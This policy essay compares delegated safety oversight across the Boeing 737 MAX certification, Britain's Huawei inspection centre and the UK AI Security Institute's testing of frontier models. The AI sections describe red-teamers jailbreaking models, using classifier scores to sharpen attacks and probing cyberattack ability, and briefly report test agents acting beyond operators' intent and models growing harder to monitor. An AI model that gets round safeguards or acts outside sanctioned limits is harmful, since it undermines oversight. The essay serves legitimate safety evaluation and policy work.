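1. The FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them.
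2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to leave to the manufacturer's unit.
3. The manufacturer's designers produce tests and analyses. Members of the unit, who are employees of the same company, check the delegated items on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA checks the items it kept, audits the unit, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate this step too.

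After the two crashes, the FAA asked an international team to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the team. The 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the FAA members had not worked on the aircraft's approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of them were engineers, and they had to cover five families of Boeing airliner as well as audit the unit.

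The reviewers did not conclude that delegation was wrong. Most aviation authorities use it because manufacturers have so many specialists. If the FAA had done all the unit's work itself, it might have needed to hire another 1,500 people, many of them from the industry it regulates. Aviation had also become very safe under this system. Over five years, airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and accidents on US airlines had killed only one passenger in more than ten years. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed to that record, but it would be hard to explain if manufacturers' employees routinely approved dangerous designs.

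### What the FAA did not learn about MCAS

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing presented the MAX as a modification of that design, so the rules required a new assessment only of the parts Boeing had changed and the areas those changes affected. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the new engines led Boeing to add software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

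Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably close to a stall, when the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

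Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to such a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which the pilots should have been able to overcome. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies supporting it, and a NASA experiment had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to react to abnormal events.

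Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but important facts did not reach the engineers who could have judged it. Boeing did not update its certification plans or some of its safety documents to cover the low-speed version. It scattered the description of MCAS among documents that were largely revisions of those for the previous 737. An FAA engineer could not have learned from these documents which sensors the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs did not fully understand the system either.

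The FAA had originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated the task to Boeing's unit. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because the system used the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

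In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem. The aircraft crashed the following day, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the pilots' manual but let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 more people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

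### Too few engineers or too close to Boeing?

The international reviewers thought a staff shortage might have left too few FAA specialists involved. Some of the FAA's engineers had little experience of key technical parts of the programme. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to resolve any concern inside their unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an FAA method better, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

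Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a harsher verdict in 2020, after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The *Final Committee Report* blames both Boeing and the FAA, and attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. In its preliminary findings, the committee had already accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

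The committee's staff also found cases in which Boeing's authorised checkers, who worked on the FAA's behalf, did not tell the agency about safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one checker raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate design changes in response to the concerns.

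Capture and understaffing are hard to tell apart here. An agency may return safety documents to a company because it has come to share the company's assumptions and trusts it, or because it has too few engineers to read them. The reviewers' evidence is stronger for the shortage than for capture, though each makes the other worse. More staff would help in either case, but would not be enough if Boeing could still leave important changes out of the documents it submitted.

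Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval had followed the rules. The House investigators replied that if an aircraft could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. Hart wrote to the FAA that as systems become more complex and interact in unexpected ways, regulations are less likely to cover every danger, so compliance does not guarantee safety. This is a serious problem for delegation, because a check against a clear rule is easier to delegate than a judgement about a danger the rules do not mention.

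### Delegation after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, and changes to them, to the FAA, including systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on critical design features. It must also approve the individual employees who do its work inside the large manufacturers, and supervisors who interfere with them can be fined.

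The FAA became more closely involved in design. It convened a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and other novel or critical areas. The larger 737 MAX 10 followed in October, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Closer scrutiny takes time, but the delay had other causes too. The MAX 7, for example, needed a redesigned engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around it.

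The FAA also took back the job of certifying finished aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), the FAA's response included limiting 737 MAX production.

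In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. That September it began a trial in which Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the two had produced comparable findings about production quality. On 20 July 2026 Boeing therefore regained the power to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). FAA inspectors still monitor the factories and expect to spend more of their time looking for problems earlier in production.

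Alternating weeks with Boeing was a sensible way for the FAA to rebuild trust, because it could compare Boeing's judgements with its own. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and similar findings cannot rule out a fault that both sides missed. The trial also covered only finished aircraft, whereas the trouble with MCAS was in the design. The FAA has therefore returned a routine inspection job to Boeing while staying more involved in judging new designs.

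### What makes delegation work

A regulator that delegates must be able to check a sample of the work well enough to disagree with it. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 items and the regulator checks 50 at random. If 20 items contain similar mistakes, the regulator has about a 64% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one item is dangerous, the chance of checking it is 5%. Random checks can expose careless habits, but they will usually miss a single bad design such as MCAS. The regulator also has to pick out new or critical items, which takes engineers experienced enough to know where to look.

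Those engineers cannot choose well unless the manufacturer tells them what has changed. A duty to disclose must apply throughout development, because a harmless system can become dangerous after the first review. The disclosure must also be usable. Boeing gave the FAA many documents, but the FAA's engineers could not tell from them how MCAS worked. A company might satisfy a badly written disclosure law in the same way, by supplying many documents without a clear explanation.

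Employees who check their own company's work also need protection. They often know more than any outsider, but their employer controls their pay and promotion and wants to meet its schedule. It helps to fine companies that interfere with them and to let them report directly to the regulator's engineers. The regulator still needs people who can understand their warnings and act on them.

The Air Force's satellite programmes lacked most of these safeguards. The Air Force had cut the staff who could check the work, and people who saw problems did not always feel able to report them. Aviation had more of the safeguards on paper, which may partly explain why delegation worked for so long before it failed with MCAS.

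Delegated checks on frontier AI would need similar conditions, and disclosure would matter even more because AI companies change their models often. If a company retrains a model after an outside team has tested it, the results may no longer apply, and the team has no way of knowing unless the company has to report the change.

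## Huawei in Britain, 2010 to 2020: inspecting equipment the state could not make

The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In 2010 Britain set up a centre to inspect telephone and internet network equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. The centre had a similar weakness because Huawei paid for it, but the government supervised it much more closely. Huawei had become a major supplier in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade, and officials worried about the risk to national security. The British state could not make this equipment itself, so the centre was a direct test of whether a government can judge technology it cannot build.

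### How the centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and paid all its costs. But its first duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). GCHQ later supervised the work through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The inspectors needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

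In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ. The National Security Adviser carried out the review and thought the centre was working well, but recommended an oversight board, which began work in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, government departments and the telephone companies. The members tried to reach agreement, but GCHQ had the final say. The board published a report every year, and the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

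The first audit found that Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. From then on, the centre's managers were to review the bonuses. Huawei drafted the job description for Hopkins's successor, who came from Microsoft. A GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, and Huawei confirmed the appointment.

Some problems with vendor funding remained ten years after the centre opened. In December 2020 the letter that gave the director authority over money and staff expired, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect that year. The board objected to this limit but was satisfied overall that the centre had stayed independent. The inspectors' findings support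 that view, because they were far harsher than a company would want from inspectors it funds.

The evidence for the inspectors' skill is less independent. Ernst & Young did not assess it, so the board's description of them as "world-class" rests on reviews by GCHQ and the NCSC, which directed their work. But the inspectors' published findings were specific enough for Huawei to dispute, and by early 2019 the company had accepted the criticism.

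Good inspectors were hard to find. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one of them then withdrew. Agencies had also put forward 67 people who could not meet the basic conditions for clearance. By the spring of 2016 the centre had 30 staff, while Huawei had about 170,000. At the end of 2019 the centre had 39.

### What the inspectors did

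The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes the inspectors' two main kinds of work. In a product evaluation, they examined one piece of equipment by itself, mostly with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they copied part of a telephone company's network, using its real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. Solution evaluations took much longer, so the inspectors aimed to do only four a year. They completed five product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019.

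The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. There was too much to read line by line, so they built tools to pick out the code that went into a product, trace how outside data moved through it, and search other products for flaws they had already found. The NCSC and the telephone companies helped choose what to inspect, giving priority to equipment where an attack would do the most damage.

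From 2012 the inspectors reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. They could make an exception for flaws serious enough to matter nationally. In 2019 they delayed giving Huawei the full details of one such flaw so that people in Britain could protect their networks first. A company's own employees would struggle to withhold details from their employer in this way without government backing.

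### Matching the inspected code to the network

A computer does not run source code directly. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. The inspectors read source code in Banbury, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. To connect the two, the inspectors had to do the following:

1. Obtain the complete source code and the tools that Huawei used to compile it.
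2. Compile the code themselves.
3. Compare the result with the binary that Huawei had released to its customers.
4. Explain any differences.

If the binary built from the source code the inspectors had read matched the one installed on Huawei's equipment in every way that mattered, they had read the right code. They called this match binary equivalence. It did not show whether the code was any good, but without it the inspectors could not be sure that their other findings applied to the equipment in use.

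They first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei had been sending them only the code that staff at headquarters had extracted for features British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it by the end of 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), so the inspectors had been working from incomplete code for about seven years.

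Even the complete code did not compile into a consistent binary. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why. The computers on which Huawei compiled its products contained old source code and leftovers from earlier work. Their makers no longer supported some of the tools, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code. A mismatch could therefore result from tampering or from a poorly managed computer, and the inspectors could not easily tell which.

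A well-run software company can normally reproduce its own products, because it needs to know what is in them to fix them. Huawei's failure to do so was therefore a problem for Huawei as well. The NCSC had "limited confidence" that the company understood what was in any given version of its software. In some respects, a few dozen outsiders with good access understood Huawei's products better than Huawei did, which is strong evidence against the claim that only builders understand a technology.

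By early 2018 Huawei and the inspectors had made one product reproducible, but no British telephone company could install that version because it was incompatible with their other equipment. The inspectors had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. But each had required a special effort for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep making that effort.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

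The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its first three reports, those of 2015 and 2016 and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The 2016 report added that Huawei's code was improving, though still below good industry practice, and that the work on binary equivalence showed promise. These assessments were generous in hindsight, since nobody had yet shown that the inspected code was the code in the networks.

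In July 2018 the board said for the first time that it could offer only limited assurance. One reason was the matching problem. Another was that many products relied on software that its supplier, another company, would stop supporting in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products. The NCSC had found this during a visit to Huawei's headquarters, and the board later noted that Huawei had missed it.

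The 2019 report was much more severe. The inspectors had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year, and the NCSC concluded that Huawei's engineering had "serious and systematic defects". The board gave detailed evidence from the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network:

- One version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut this to six full and 17 partial copies in a later version, but that version still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.
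- Programmers can copy data in memory with functions that check whether it will fit or with older ones that do not. An attacker may be able to take over a machine by sending more data than an unchecked function has room for. On a part of the base station exposed to outside traffic, about one in eight uses of such functions was unsafe, although Huawei's own rules banned them.
- Some code gave an unsafe function a name that included the word "safe". The board thought that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

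The NCSC found one problem by choosing for itself what evidence to check. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, along with some evidence that its staff followed it. NCSC staff then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei let its developers use an unmanageable number of versions of it, some with known flaws.

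The board did not accuse China of sabotage, and the NCSC did not believe that state interference had caused the defects. The NCSC thought that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no back doors, a stronger claim than the board had made. The inspectors could not rule out back doors in binaries they could not match to source code, and an attacker can use an accidental flaw in much the same way as a deliberate one.

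Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities and pointed out that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement. It had also asked Huawei for a plan to repair the base station software and extended the deadline, but still had not received a plan it found credible.

The next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), covered 2019 and again gave limited assurance. That year the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The four mobile companies were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the inspectors had to analyse each one. In 2020 Huawei repaired many faults, but the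 board saw no overall improvement in quality.

Limited assurance did not mean that British networks had become less safe. The board thought the inspections had made the risks easier to manage, because telephone companies knew about the defects and could plan around them. But the board had no power over what those companies bought. One company had installed a text-message system despite problems reported by the inspectors, and by 2018 it had not moved to a version the inspectors could evaluate. The NCSC could direct Huawei to repair equipment in an emergency, but did not think this would work routinely.

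### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the government let telephone companies use Huawei's equipment despite the critical reports of 2018 and 2019. The companies had to follow a plan to limit the risks, and the plan included the centre's inspections. On 14 July the government announced that the companies would have to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

The main change was in American policy. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and a year later tightened its controls on products made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other components. The NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could not provide enough assurance for some of the redesigned products, so it advised telephone companies to stop buying them.

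The centre already had some experience of this, because Huawei had begun replacing American parts in 2019. Judging by the first modified products, the inspectors would need more people and more skill in analysing hardware to be as confident as before. That is plausible given how hard the Pentagon found it to check chips for tampering. The sanctions also delayed the centre's purchases of tools and equipment, and in November 2020 it had to move to a new company that was not on the blacklist.

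The official reason for the removal was that the inspectors might not be able to judge the new equipment, not that they had found the old equipment too dangerous. Huawei's poor engineering probably contributed too, because its methods varied so much that the NCSC could not assume findings about one product applied to the next. The board had no part in the decision, and we cannot tell from its account how much pressure from Washington influenced ministers.

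### What would work for AI

The inspectors had source code, equipment and contact with engineers, and the NCSC could choose its own evidence. The most useful lesson for AI is that an inspector would need comparable access, including to the people who trained the model, and the right to ask for things the company had not offered. Even then, access can easily fall short, as it did when the Huawei inspectors worked for years from incomplete code.

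Vendor funding might suit AI too, because a company can pay specialists more than a civil service can. The government would need to control the choice of director and the list of models to inspect, and to have enough experts of its own to supervise the inspectors, as GCHQ had. The budget should not depend on a letter the company must renew each year. Huawei agreed to fund and undergo inspection because it was under suspicion and wanted to keep its British customers. An AI company that can already sell freely has less reason to agree unless the law requires it.

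Governments could easily copy the annual public reports, but they might struggle to match their candour. British officials could say that they had only limited assurance about Huawei, a foreign company they already distrusted. Officials would find it harder to say this about a domestic company that ministers were counting on for economic growth.

Inspecting source code works less well for AI models. People write source code, and an inspector can point to the line that copies data without checking its size. A model's weights are set by training, and no one can read through those billions of numbers to find the part that would help someone make a weapon. Inspectors can read the training code, but it describes the learning process rather than what the model learned. They therefore have to rely much more on pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and safeguards before release.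 These tests have the same weakness as tests for hidden circuits in chips.

Checking that the deployed product is the one that was inspected is easier for AI in one respect. An inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the inspector can check for a match without repeating the training. But British telephone companies had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, while many frontier models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the inspector would need access to those computers. The developer can also change the instructions and filters around a model without changing its weights, so a matching fingerprint would not show that the whole system still behaved as it had in the tests.

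## The United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: a well-funded testing institute without a statute

The British government funds the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whereas Huawei itself paid for the British centre that inspected its equipment. UK AISI tests leading American models before their release and has found serious flaws in their safeguards. It needs the companies' invitation to do this, because no British law entitles it to see a model or block its release.

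### Hiring the experts

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth wrote a few months later that the responsible department had employed just one full-time frontier AI researcher at the time. In November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, calls it the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI in the public interest.

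In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. It continued to test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI and also advised the prime minister. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, which supervised the Huawei inspections.

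The AI Security Institute got these people partly by loosening the usual rules. According to a job advert on Jobs Radar, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance, and the job is outside the pay framework that government normally uses for digital specialists. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. This eases the clearance problem that the Huawei centre had but doesn't remove it. The highest clearance usually requires ten years of residence in Britain, so some of the best foreign recruits won't be able to see the most sensitive intelligence.

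A salary of £145,000 is high for a civil servant, but AI companies can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. The institute has to attract people in other ways, and the chance to examine unreleased models is probably one of them. If so, a company that withdrew its models would also make recruiting harder.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's budget at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, which has about $15 million this year. That implies a little under $90 million, or roughly £66 million. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not give the amount for each.

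Computing power was part of the plan from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) linked the new body to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Its 5,448 chips are each roughly comparable to the Nvidia H100. OpenAI had over 300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI is big enough to research safeguards and run models that anyone can download, but not to train a rival to the leading commercial models.

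Keeping senior people has been harder than hiring them. Beaumont became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, was director by 13 October 2026, the date of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing. Irving appeared at the same hearing as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution. These changes at the top do not show how many testers leave each year, but losing a chief scientist matters in a field where few people have done the job before.

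The hearing also showed how people move between government and AI companies. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff. A month earlier Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had complained about another appointment. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. These connections mean that some officials will be testing the products of former colleagues, and perhaps of future employers, though they don't show that the institute has been lenient with any company.

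### How the institute tests a model before release

The institute tests models both before and after release and uses the results to help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A pre-deployment evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. The institute and the developer agree what the testers may use, how long they have, and what each side may publish. The developer can refuse any of this.
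2. The developer supplies the model, usually through a remote connection. It may provide the version that customers will get, a version with the safeguards reduced, or both.
3. The testers choose tasks that stand in for a real danger. For biology these might be questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and for hacking, a simulated company network to break into.
4. They try to draw out the model's full ability, by rewording instructions, giving it software tools and letting it make many attempts.
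5. They compare the results with what people can do. Experts may attempt the same tasks, or novices may try them with and without the model's help.
6. They report to the developer, which can repair the faults before release, release the model anyway or delay it.
7. The public sees whatever the institute and the developer choose to publish, often a few paragraphs in the developer's system card and sometimes a separate post by the institute. Details that would help an attacker stay private.

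The version of the model that testers receive in the second step determines what they can measure. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, its safeguards may be working, but testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it could otherwise explain the chemistry. If they also receive a version without safeguards, they can measure the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. They need both measurements because a thief who stole the model, or a user who found a way around its safeguards, could use those capabilities without the protection.

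Outside testers are at the greatest disadvantage in the fourth step. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions, and its developer has had months to learn what works. A test can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capability, but rarely an upper bound. Testers can also underestimate a model by making too few attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a single trial will probably fail and suggest that the model can't do it, yet an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

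### What each level of access allows

A tester with more access can rule out more explanations for a result. In principle, each level listed below includes the earlier ones, although a company may grant one and withhold another.

| What the testers can use | What they can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The interface that customers use | Whether the product gives dangerous help, and how hard its safeguards are to get round | What the model could do without the safeguards |
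| A version with safeguards reduced | How capable the underlying model is on the chosen tasks | Whether better instructions, or a different setting, would bring out more |
| The model's written reasoning, and scores from the filters around it | Why an attack worked, and whether the model treated the task as a test | Whether the written reasoning reflects what really produced the answer |
| Training records | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, and what behaviour the developer rewarded | What the model learned from that training |
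| The weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and whether the deployed file is the one they tested | What most of the numbers do, since nobody can yet read a whole model |

The institute has gone well beyond the first level. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that included deep access to their systems. OpenAI gave the testers unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. Anthropic let them see the scores its classifiers gave their attacks. Testers can use these scores to find which attempts nearly worked and improve them, so an attack that might take an outsider weeks may take them a day. This makes the test harsher than most real attacks, and the company can fix the weakness before a patient criminal finds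 it.

Training records and weights are harder to get. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, but companies closely guard the weights of their best models. For the most capable closed models, the institute is like a Huawei inspector who could run the equipment and talk to the engineers but could not take the source code away. It has few ways to look for a fault that appears only in response to a rare signal, a problem the Pentagon's chip testers also failed to solve.

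### What the tests have found

By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, which is a general method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question in that area. It took them about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

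That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models and one team of attackers, and protection varied a good deal between companies. The red-teamers also found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing seven hours of an expert's time might deter a casual user, and it gives the company longer to notice and block a suspicious account, but it would not deter a government or a well-organised terrorist group.

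A reporter who visited the institute in May 2026 watched four experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). When the chatbot refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

The institute measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Its 2025 trends report found that this length was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, gave the institute's May 2026 finding that the length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, or growing about fivefold a year. The latest models were well above even that trend. Because the figure came from the government's own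 staff, the minister did not have to rely on the companies' account of what their products could do.

The institute also tests whether models can carry out whole cyberattacks. In spring 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

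Developers have acknowledged some of the institute's findings in their own documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, records that the institute found several ways past the model's built-in refusals. A separate monitor flagged the answers produced by all but one of these attacks, which got through every layer and which OpenAI was still fixing. In April 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5, the institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. Transformer reports that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities found by the institute, and none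 found by its American counterpart.

This is good evidence of skill, since a company has little reason to advertise flaws that do not exist. It is weaker evidence about what the institute misses, and the institute has also made errors of judgement in its own work. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute each reported that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had done things in tests that their operators did not intend. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all these incidents, which implies that the government's own experts had not followed good practice. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and it is now restricting internet access and monitoring its tests as they run. A body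 that studies dangerous abilities can itself cause accidents, so someone needs to check its safety too.

The institute's methods may also become less informative. In May 2026 the institute drew on 25 expert interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and in December it warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The bill that has not arrived

Britain began with voluntary commitments in 2023, when it encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit (UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*). Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. The government also told the Commons science committee that it would soon consult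 on a bill and give the institute a legal basis, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

By October 2026 there was still no such bill. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power. When an MP argued in May that voluntary commitments were not enough, a minister replied that existing regulations already applied to AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*). Those regulations may cover a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic tool, but they do little about a model that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone has used it.

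The summer's incidents increased the pressure on the government. On 4 September Onwurah asked whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient and what companies had to report after such an incident. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, was mostly worried about present harms such as discrimination, deepfake sexual images and the profiling of prisoners. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and stop developers from passing liability on to their customers. A regulator designed for that work would need lawyers and discrimination experts at least as much as people who can test a model for hacking skills, so the proposal would only partly fill the gap in frontier AI oversight.

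Narayan was not convinced that a bill was needed. On 23 September he told the Commons business committee that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. But at the Labour conference around the same time, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

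This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a license, but that is different from a ban on training. More importantly, copyright law does not regulate model safety, and it does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in Texas and selling access to it in Britain.

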